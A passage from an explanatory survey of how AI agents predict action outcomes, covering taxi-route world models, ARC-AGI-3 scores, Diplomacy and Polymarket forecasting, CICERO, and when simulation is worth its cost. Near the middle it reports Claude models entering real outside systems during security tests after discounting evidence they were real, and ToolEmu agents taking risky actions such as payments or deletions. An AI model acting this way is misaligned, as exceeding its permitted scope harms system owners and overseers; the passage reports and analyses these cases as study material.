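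The engine also needs correct values for T and Z. The rules of the Tiger problem supply them, but nobody has these values for an ordinary kitchen. In a kitchen, the engine would have to start from general knowledge about where people leave mugs and correct it from observations.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

General knowledge can also fail when an agent ends up in a situation its training didn't cover. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example had a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest. The networks never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

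One network learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new journeys. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then imposed detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, a program replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from the taxi's new position. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

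| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path examples average roughly 40 turns, so at a rate of 1% per turn, only about a third of routes would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route invalid. The network's training examples only included taxis on efficient routes, whereas the random walks also included taxis in many unusual places.

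Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, since nearly 100% of each taxi network's next turns were legal. To show how little such a score can mean, Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

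The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' activations and reached a different conclusion. They used probes to test whether each network represented intersections and streets. They also changed the position stored in the activations to see whether the network would choose the right move for the new position.

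| Test | Random walks | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that the researchers could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time | 99.6% | 12.7% |
| Moves for which a probe found the correct next intersection | 89.2% | 23.5% |
| Intersections where changing the stored position usually produced the right new move | 94.0% | 14.9% |

The random-walk network had an accurate map and used it, but its routes went wrong because it sometimes misidentified its current intersection. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current one is weak, the network can confuse it with another. These errors were most common on long journeys when the destination was still far away. Positions at least 60 moves into a journey and at least 20 moves from its end made up only 0.1% of ordinary cases, but 5.4% of cases in one of the tests.

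When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The shortest-path network had learned the direction of its destination but very little of the map, so simulating the next few turns would hardly help it. It would need an actual map or training on more varied routes. The random-walk network already has the map it needs, so it would probably gain more from a reading of its current position.

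### Rules the agent has to discover

Agents can handle a change in the rules more easily when someone tells them about it. In an early test, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) gave language models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones, although their scores showed some ability to apply the new rules. An agent that knows the new rule can apply it one digit at a time to get the answer, much as reasoning models now solve planning tasks with renamed actions.

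If nobody states the rule, the agent has to experiment. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability. At each step the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no description of the objects, rules or goal. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many people needed on their first try (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

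The games were very hard for language models at first. The best score at launch was 0.51%, and in May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, in results the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard test | With the provider's memory features |
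|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The memory features, which preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long conversations, make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6.

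Memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned before each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard test, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the memory features, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the lowest came from the setting with no extra reasoning. An agent that has to discover rules depends on the results of its earlier experiments, and if it loses them, it can't easily compensate by reasoning more.

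Once an agent has discovered the rules, it can simulate specific futures. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had invented. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own simulators. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

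Zeng and colleagues built this procedure into a system called Schema. A language model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has observed, and plans inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the standard test and 95.35% with Schema. The system reran games where it scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score, but the gain is too large for this to explain most of it. Better record-keeping may explain more.

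ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other agents that work similarly. Tycho, which plans with a program it has tried to prove wrong, scored 100% on the public games. Retrodict must show that a proposed rule would reproduce its recorded history before it uses any moves to test the rule.

Frontier models can now learn unfamiliar rules from a few experiments. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels. But an action in these games always has the same effect, and a failed experiment wastes only a few moves. An experiment in a real kitchen or a company's database can do damage.

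### Side effects and steps that can't be undone

The usual way of doing a task can produce the intended result and still cause harm, because the agent doesn't consider what else the action will change. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2024) introduces ToolEmu, a system for finding such cases safely. GPT-4 simulates the agent's tools. When the agent tries to send a payment or delete a file, GPT-4 writes what the tool would return, and the action isn't carried out.

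The benchmark had 144 tasks and 36 sets of tools, and the instructions often left out something the agent needed to be careful about. Even the safest agent took risky actions in 23.9% of tasks. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures the system found would also be failures in reality.

These agents are now old, but the method is still evidence about simulation. A language model of the same generation could often predict the harmful result when asked to predict results, so some of the agents might have avoided the harm if they had made such a prediction before acting.

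Looking for more information can have unwanted side effects, even though it usually seems safe. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. In standard decision theory, free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker can ignore it, but information with such side effects isn't free. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice when looking has side effects like these.

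Zhang used 60 short stories in which the agent can read some records and then travel back in time once. In most stories, it can make one change in the past. In the main condition, whatever the agent has read stays true after it travels back, so reading a record can prevent the change the agent needs to make.

In one story, a dance troupe can perform only if somebody has loaded a dragon's head onto its van and the troupe goes to the right gate. People forget the head 7 times in 10. The agent can go back, load the head and tell the troupe which gate to use.

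A notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. An agent that reads only the notice is certain to succeed. If it looks at the photo first, its chance of success falls to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head left behind, in which case the head can't be loaded.

Half of the stories contained a trap like the photo. Each model played each of them 12 times under this rule and 12 times under a rule where reading was harmless. A program calculated the best possible choices for comparison.

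| Model | Read the trap when harmless | Read the trap when harmful | Success when harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% |
| Best possible play | – | 0% | 91% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule but didn't apply it before reading a trap. They played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. After a trap had ruled out a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it, and Sonnet usually wrote that the attempt would fail. They also went on reading most of the records they needed.

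In a story about framing some scrolls, Haiku wrote that acting immediately would succeed with probability 0.6. It also wrote that if the framer's photo showed the scrolls unframed, the task would fail whatever it did. The photo would show this 7 times in 10, so reading it first lowered the chance of success to 0.3. Haiku had everything it needed to compare the two options, but it read the photo without comparing them. In the same story, DeepSeek Flash reasoned that reading the photo could only reduce its chances, and it acted immediately.

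Looking one step ahead would have prevented these mistakes without any new facts, and a reminder was often enough to make the models do it. When Zhang added one sentence to the rule, warning that reading a record can make some changes impossible, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read between a third and a half fewer traps. When the same warning appeared under every record, they read the trap in only 3%, 6% and 1% of games, respectively. The warning didn't identify the dangerous record, so the models must have worked that out themselves. The warning did not help GPT-4o-mini.

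The stories are artificial, and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted them, which may matter because two of the tested models belong to the same family. The rates also depend on the wording, since paraphrasing the rule raised Sonnet's rate of trap reading by 21 points. Real tasks may be harder in one respect, because they rarely include a rule describing the downside of looking.

### A wrong assumption about the situation

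Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that the setting was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Predicting the result of each step would not have corrected this mistake, because a prediction that assumes nothing is real will include no real harm. The agent has to treat that assumption as uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a system being real, then sees something that is 50 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The correction formula for belief states raises the probability to 34%, which gives the agent good reason to stop and ask the people running the test to check the setup. If the agent had started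 from zero, no evidence could have raised the probability, because the formula would be multiplying zero.

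## What if the outcome depends on what others do?

An agent that knows every rule of its environment can still mispredict what an action will do if someone else acts at the same time. Suppose the kitchen robot opens the window just as its owner comes in and leaves the front door open. The open window and door together create a draught that neither would have caused alone. The outcome of opening the window is context-dependent, because it depends on a decision the owner hadn't made when the robot looked around the room.

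### Averaging over what others might do

Let b stand for everything the other actors do while the agent takes action a. The probability of an outcome o′ is then a sum over every possible combination b:

p(o′ | h, a) = Σ p(b | h, a) × p(o′ | h, a, b)

The first factor is the probability that the others do b. The second is the probability of the outcome given everyone's actions. If everyone chooses in secret at the same time, the first factor is the same for all the agent's options. If the others see the agent's action first, the agent has to predict their reaction to each option separately.

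Suppose an agent in a board game has two opponents on its borders and can either attack or defend. Each opponent stays put with probability 0.6 and invades with probability 0.4, independently of the other. Attacking gains the agent 10 points if both opponents stay put, but it leaves the agent's home empty, so the agent loses 10 points if either invades. Defending gains 1 point whatever the opponents do.

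| What the opponents do | Probability | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay put | 0.36 | +10 | +1 |
| Only the first invades | 0.24 | −10 | +1 |
| Only the second invades | 0.24 | −10 | +1 |
| Both invade | 0.16 | −10 | +1 |
| Average | | −2.8 | +1 |

In the most likely combination, both stay put. An agent that plans only for this combination expects 10 points and attacks. An agent that averages over all four combinations defends, and scores 3.8 points more on average.

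The agent also needs to know whether the opponents coordinate. If they always invade together or not at all, both stay put with probability 0.6. Attacking is then worth 2 points and becomes the better choice, although each opponent is as likely to invade as before.

### Predicting the next board and the next price

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse language models perform when they have to anticipate what other people will do. In one condition, the models received everyone's actions and only had to work out the result. In the other, they received only the agent's own actions.

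The team's first source of data was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. The team took about 33,000 games that people had played online without negotiating, and kept those that a rules engine (a program that applies the game's rules) could reproduce exactly. The seven-player games supplied 940,000 transitions from one board position to the next.

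The second source was Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events and a share's price reflects how likely traders think an event is. The team used 79 million orders from 4,176 markets to build about a million examples in which a model has to predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Even a full list of orders isn't enough to determine the answer, because the records leave out the offers waiting to be filled.

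OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol were prompted at a low reasoning setting, while two small Qwen3 models were first trained further on 20,000 examples from each source. A Diplomacy prediction counts as correct only if every unit and supply centre on the next board is right.

| Model | Diplomacy, everyone's orders | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, everyone's orders | Polymarket, own orders only |
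|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Simple rule: every known order succeeds, all other units stay put | 51.1% | 7.7% | – | – |

Almost all of the 20.8% comes from easy rounds, in which players only withdraw beaten units or add and remove units. Qwen3-8B predicted 40.0% of those boards from the agent's own orders. In movement rounds, where units fight over the same places, it predicted 1.8%, about the same as the simple rule.

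The GPT-6 models also had trouble with the rules, since the simple rule beat both of them when everyone's orders were known. Their prompts included no map, and a higher reasoning setting might have helped, so 40.5% probably underestimates how well current models can work out the result of a known set of orders.

The loss was much smaller in Polymarket, where the agent in most examples had just placed a large order that could move the price by itself. In those cases, knowing the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only about one point, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing. An agent therefore needs to know less about other people when its own action largely determines the result.

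### What more data, size and history changed

More training data made the models much better at applying the rules of Diplomacy but hardly better at anticipating opponents. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training examples | Everyone's orders, all rounds | Everyone's orders, movement rounds | Own orders, all rounds | Own orders, movement rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 48.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
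| 20,000 | 59.7% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| 80,000 | 74.7% | 49.8% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| 320,000 | 88.4% | 77.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |

With 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B reached 93.8% when it had everyone's orders and 24.4% when it had only its own. With 20,000 examples, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 8 billion (20.5%) when each had only its own orders. In Polymarket, more data raised accuracy from 62.0% to 71.6% with everyone's orders and from 56.6% to 64.9% without them.

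A record of earlier rounds helped a little. GPT-6-Sol improved from 7.5% to 11.9% when it saw one previous round, but only to 9.8% when it saw ten. In movement rounds, no model reached 2% with any length of history.

The team also asked models to write down the other players' orders before predicting the board. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.8% to 22.9% and GPT-6-Sol's from 7.5% to 11.9%. When the rules engine computed the result of GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders, the score rose to 17.1%, so some of the model's errors came from misapplying the rules.

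A model can score near zero in movement rounds and still predict many of the other players' individual orders. DipNet, a network trained on far more human games, predicted 45.9% of these orders correctly, the best result in the study, but got only 0.1% of movement boards completely right. With an independent 46% chance of predicting each order correctly, a forecaster would get ten orders all right about once in 2,400 attempts.

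Counting exactly predicted boards tests only a model's best single guess. To average over the alternatives, an agent also needs sensible probabilities for them, which this count doesn't measure. The Polymarket test did score the whole predicted distribution of price changes (lower is better). Qwen3-8B scored 0.29 cents with everyone's orders and 0.32 without them, compared with 0.37 for a forecast of no change.

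### Plans that succeed only inside the model

Ni and colleagues next had models simulate five rounds of Diplomacy, and scored the predicted positions of individual units out of 100. When Qwen3-8B was given every player's orders, it scored 94.1 in the fifth round using its own earlier predictions, and 97.9 when it received the true board each round. When it was given only the agent's orders, it scored 55.4 and 86.5. Errors accumulate faster without the other players' orders because the model predicts opponents' responses to boards that never existed.

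In another test, the team replaced the agent's orders with alternatives, held the other players' orders fixed, and used the engine to find out what would have changed. In cases where the new orders would have led to exactly the same board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time when it had only the agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time when it had everyone's.

These false effects can arise when the model predicts one set of opponents' moves for the original orders and another for the alternative. The difference between the two boards then looks like a result of the agent's choice. A program could avoid this by using the same predicted moves for every option, as long as the opponents can't see which option the agent takes.

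The GPT-6 models behaved differently. GPT-6-Sol predicted false effects in 40.4% of cases when given only the agent's orders and in 83.3% when given everyone's. Its answers also varied within 14 of 17 groups of identical prompts, so some of the differences it predicted were random.

To test complete plans, the team used DipNet to choose the agent's orders for ten rounds inside a simulator, then replayed those orders in the real game. Six other copies of DipNet played the opponents. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

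| Simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, own orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, own orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, everyone's orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol, everyone's orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When DipNet chose each order on the real board instead, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. Part of the shortfall in the table comes from following a ten-round plan without looking at the board again. Qwen3-8B's plans fell 14 points short even when the simulator received everyone's orders. Imagining the opponents' orders added about 8 points to the shortfall and made the plans look far safer than they were.

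Simulation also helped little with choosing a single move. In each movement round, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, and a simulator predicted the board after each. When given the opponents' actual orders, the Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples chose almost as well as the rules engine. Without those orders, comparing candidates gave the agent almost no benefit. As the agent considered more candidates, the predicted gains kept rising but the real gains did not, an example of the optimiser's curse.

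Players in a real game don't see their opponents' orders in advance, so the first result is an upper limit. The second result doesn't show that averaging over replies would fail, because the agent judged each candidate by a single predicted board, the same mistake that leads to the bad attack in the two-opponent example. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a distribution of replies but did not test it.

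Their DipNet opponents were also unusual because they always give the same orders in the same situation. A simulator trained on DipNet's games might have predicted those orders very well, but people vary their play and adapt. The team could run the planning tests only in Diplomacy because Polymarket has no engine that shows what a different order would have done.

### Diplomacy agents that averaged over replies

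Researchers at Meta had built agents that plan against a distribution several years earlier. Their best-known system, CICERO, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it predicted the other players by combining two assumptions: people tend to do what people usually do in such positions, and they tend to do what benefits them. For given expectations about everyone else, the predicted probability that a player takes action b is proportional to:

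τ(b) × exp(Q(b) / λ)

Here τ(b) is the probability of the action according to a network trained to imitate human players, and Q(b) is the action's expected value to the player. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habit. Suppose players in an ally's position keep their promises 80% of the time, but betrayal is worth one point more to this ally than keeping the promise. The predicted chance of betrayal is 40% with λ = 1 and 65% with λ = 0.5. With a very large λ, it stays close to 20%. Each player's best action depends on what the others do, so the program repeats the calculation to refine all the predictions together.

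The imitation network also took the conversation as input. In one game, CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and moved its own fleet back. When England replied with hostility, CICERO predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

CICERO chose its own orders by first sampling 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions. It then adjusted the weight of each combination, because players who talk in private can coordinate, like the two opponents who invade together. It picked the action that did best against the weighted combinations, with a small preference for actions that fitted its conversations. In 40 online games against 82 people, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

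That result comes from the whole system, including negotiation, so an earlier study without negotiation gives a better idea of what the search contributed. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the agent considered up to 30 likely actions for each player and looked one step ahead. With a fairly large λ, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network alone and scored much higher in play. With a smaller λ, it still beat search that ignored human habits, by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy.

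*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later agent that also allowed for uncertainty about λ. It assumed that each opponent might follow habit closely or hardly at all, while its own play was close to pure self-interest.

The play of these agents suggests that, to choose well, an agent needs reasonable probabilities for what others will do and an accurate way to work out the result of each combination of moves. It doesn't need to predict the next board exactly. But Diplomacy supplied exact rules and a record of 125,261 human games, which few other settings can match.

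CICERO's model of people was also limited. It treated conversation only as evidence about the current turn's moves and didn't model how a message might affect a relationship later. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined two dozen further games and found that CICERO won through strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion.

Language models don't gain much from reading the negotiations. When Ni and colleagues added players' messages to the prompt, GPT-6-Sol's score with only the agent's orders rose from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it also rose to 10.2% when they blanked out the messages' text. Negotiating can even interfere with planning. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 played Diplomacy considerably worse when the players could talk.

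### Working out what a person believes

Imitating past behaviour works less well when somebody acts on an unusual belief. Suppose someone moves a woman's mug to the cabinet while she is looking away. A simulator that tracks only the mug may predict that she will go to the cabinet, but she will look where she left it.

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) presents MENTIS, a system for such cases. A language model first writes down the physical situation and what each person believes, wants and feels. It then works out what one person can see and know, simulates the result of each action that person might take, and scores the results. The test used 448 short scenes in text, pictures or video, each with six possible next actions. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight language models.

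| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Chain of thought | 74.6 |
| Most common answer from six chains of thought | 77.9 |
| Written description of physical and mental states, no simulation | 82.6 |
| Full system with simulation | 87.9 |
| Full system without mental states | 75.8 |
| People | 98.5 |

The improvement over a direct answer was largest in scenes about relations between people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 26.4 points in those scenes and 14.0 points in scenes about objects and resources. Replacing the model's simulated results with correct ones raised its overall score from 90.7 to 94.2, more than correcting any other single step.

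The 12-point drop from removing mental states probably overstates their value. The reduced system did worse than taking the most common of six answers, which suggests that removing them also disrupted the later steps. The full system scored 5.3 points higher than the written description, but it includes more than simulation, and there was no placebo like Chen and Chen's shuffled predictions.

People scored 98.5, so the scenes contain nearly all the information needed to predict what someone will do. In such cases, an agent can close much of the gap by reasoning about beliefs it would otherwise overlook. A Diplomacy player tries to hide that information, and better reasoning can't uncover a plan that has left no evidence. Fei and Zhao include an equation that averages over other people's actions, but their test asks for one person's next action, not for a plan that works against several possible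 replies.

*Social World Models* (2025) comes closer to testing decisions. Its agents predicted the next social state in a simulated conversation before revising what they were about to say. On a difficult set of conversations, this improved results for most combinations of models, by up to 18%. The effects differed between cooperative and competitive settings.

### Predicting a crowd

When thousands of people are involved, an agent may do better to predict their combined behaviour. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B models to predict how prices on Polymarket and a similar site, Kalshi, change after news. One model estimates the probability that each recent news story will drive the next move, and another predicts how far the price would move in response to that story. The forecast is the average:

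predicted price = current price + Σ p(story i drives the move) × predicted move for story i

The sum has the same form as averaging over opponents' replies, but it runs over news stories instead of traders' actions. The table shows how often the forecast got the direction right in cases that a language model later linked to at least one story.

| Method | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 71.1% | 53.4% |
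| Trained models, which predict the driving story | 84.5% | 68.5% |
| Trained models, with the story chosen in hindsight | 89.4% | 84.4% |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the last row that the main difficulty is identifying the right story in advance. They may be right, but the language model that chose the story had already been given the price change, so its choice could reveal whether the price had risen or fallen. That would make the improvement look larger than it is.

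The advantage was much smaller across all cases. On Kalshi, the trained models got the direction right 58.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.5. On Polymarket, they were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a forecasting model that used only past prices. The researchers suggest that trading itself causes more of the movements on Polymarket than on Kalshi, since 42% of Polymarket's large moves later reversed, compared with 17% of Kalshi's.

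Predicting the crowd as a whole therefore seems to work best when many people respond to the same public event. It is less useful to a trader who wants to predict the effect of a large order, because the model treats every event as coming from outside the market and never learns how other traders respond to an order.

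## Do agents know when to simulate and how to use the result?

Looking one step ahead at three candidate actions takes seven model calls instead of one. An agent that did this at every step would often make the extra calls without learning anything useful. So an agent that can simulate also has to decide whether a simulation is worth running and how to use the result.

### When a simulation is worth its cost

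Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out the usual standard for metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives their definition of the value of a computation: the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for computing. The agent should act as soon as no available computation has a positive value.

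Let μ(a) be the expected value of action a as the agent now sees it, and μ(a | r) its expected value after a simulation gives the result r. If the agent acts straight after one simulation with cost c, the value of that simulation is:

E[ maxₐ μ(a | r) ] − maxₐ μ(a) − c

The first term averages over the results the simulation might give. It exceeds the second only if at least one of those results would make the agent choose differently.

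For the kitchen robot, opening the window is worth 10 − 30p and running the fan is worth 5, where p is the chance that the papers scatter. Suppose a heavy book lies on the papers, so the robot knows that p is either 1% or 10%, depending on the wind. Opening the window is then worth either 9.7 or 7. Both are more than 5, so the robot would open the window even after a perfect simulation of the wind, and the simulation isn't worth any computation.

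An inaccurate simulator can be worthless for the same reason. Without the book, if the simulator falsely warns of a gust in 20% of ordinary kitchens, a single run can't change the robot's choice, because one warning raises the chance of scattered papers to only about 16%. Two warnings in a row raise it to about 42%, and the robot should then switch to the fan.

| What the robot does before choosing | Average gain per kitchen, before costs |
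|---|---|
| One simulation, with false warnings in 20% of ordinary kitchens | 0 |
| The same, with a second simulation after a warning | 0.59 |
| One simulation, with false warnings in 10% of ordinary kitchens | 0.41 |
| Finds out for certain whether the kitchen is draughty | 0.95 |

The second row assumes that the simulator's errors are independent. A simulator that mistakes a patterned curtain for a moving one will probably repeat the error, and then the second simulation adds little.

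Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that considers only the next simulation tends to stop too early, because changing its choice often takes more than one, as it does here. They also prove that the best strategy's average number of simulations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each simulation. If the penalty is 0.05 points, the robot should run at most 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 simulations on average.

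The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. After one simulated success and one simulated failure of the second action, the agent again considers both rates equally likely. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, however much the agent has already spent. An agent that decides well can therefore occasionally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

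Hay and colleagues also object to the common practice of choosing what to simulate next with rules from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and loses money on every bad pull. RAP uses such a rule in its tree search. Simulating a bad action, however, usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore give too little attention to actions that look poor so far, and they don't specify when to stop simulating and act. The rules that Hay and colleagues derived for simulations did better in one-off decisions and in the board game Go.

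Working out the value of each computation takes computation too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none when the reasoner is already good, because an agent without metareasoning reaches the same answer with less computation. A little metareasoning can do better than either. In practice, an agent needs a quick estimate of whether a simulation could change its choice.

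### How brains may choose between habit and planning

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that brains decide when to rely on searching ahead by comparing the uncertainty of two systems. The model-free system stores a single value for each action, while the model-based system searches ahead. When their estimates differ, the brain uses the less uncertain estimate.

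The proposal accounts for experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then collect food. The experimenters then made the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and watched whether the rats still pressed. The rats pressed much less after moderate training, but kept pressing after long training, as expected if they were using a stored value that contains no information about which food the lever brings.

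In the model, search is more certain early on because it makes better use of limited experience. But each step of search adds some error, so stored values are more certain for well-practised actions several steps away from the reward. Rats that had to learn two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the food's value even after long training. The model reproduces this because the rats' experience was spread over more possibilities. Damage to one brain area prevented rats from forming the habit, while damage to another made them act from habit even after moderate training.

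Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of these results, not exact rates of pressing. In their model, the only drawback of search is the errors it adds, whereas Kool (2018) emphasises that planning also takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value. An agent also needs to consider more than its uncertainty. The robot with the book on its papers may be very unsure about the wind and still have no reason to simulate it.

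### Agents with an exact simulator

In January 2026, Qian and colleagues tested whether agents can decide when to simulate. They used nine vision-language models (language models that also accept images) from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

Four of the tasks were interactive: crossing the ice in FrozenLake, finding a target in a realistic 3D room, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. In these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try moves and see images of what would happen. The other tasks were four sets of questions about spatial relations in pictures. For these, a video model called Wan2.1 generated a clip from the agent's written request, and the agent saw up to three of its frames.

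Each agent worked under three conditions: with no information about the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to use it before every real action.

| Model | Interactive tasks where it chose to simulate | Success, no simulator | Success, optional simulator | Success, forced to simulate | Picture questions where it chose to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% | 10% |
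| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% | 37% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% | 1% |

Six of the nine models did worse on the interactive tasks when they had the option of using a simulator, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none improved by more than 2. On the picture questions, average accuracy changed by at most one point. The simulator for the interactive tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so wrong predictions can't explain those results. The agents either didn't ask for a simulation when it would have helped or didn't make good use of the results.

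Some of the smaller changes probably had nothing to do with simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 navigation tasks, yet 31% of its results switched between success and failure when the simulator was offered, about equally in each direction. GPT-5 never simulated on the picture questions, but about 13% of its answers on the largest set changed between right and wrong. Chance could explain such changes, since each model did each task only once per condition, and so could the longer prompt needed to offer the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick's loss of 8 points is better evidence of misuse because the model simulated in almost every task.

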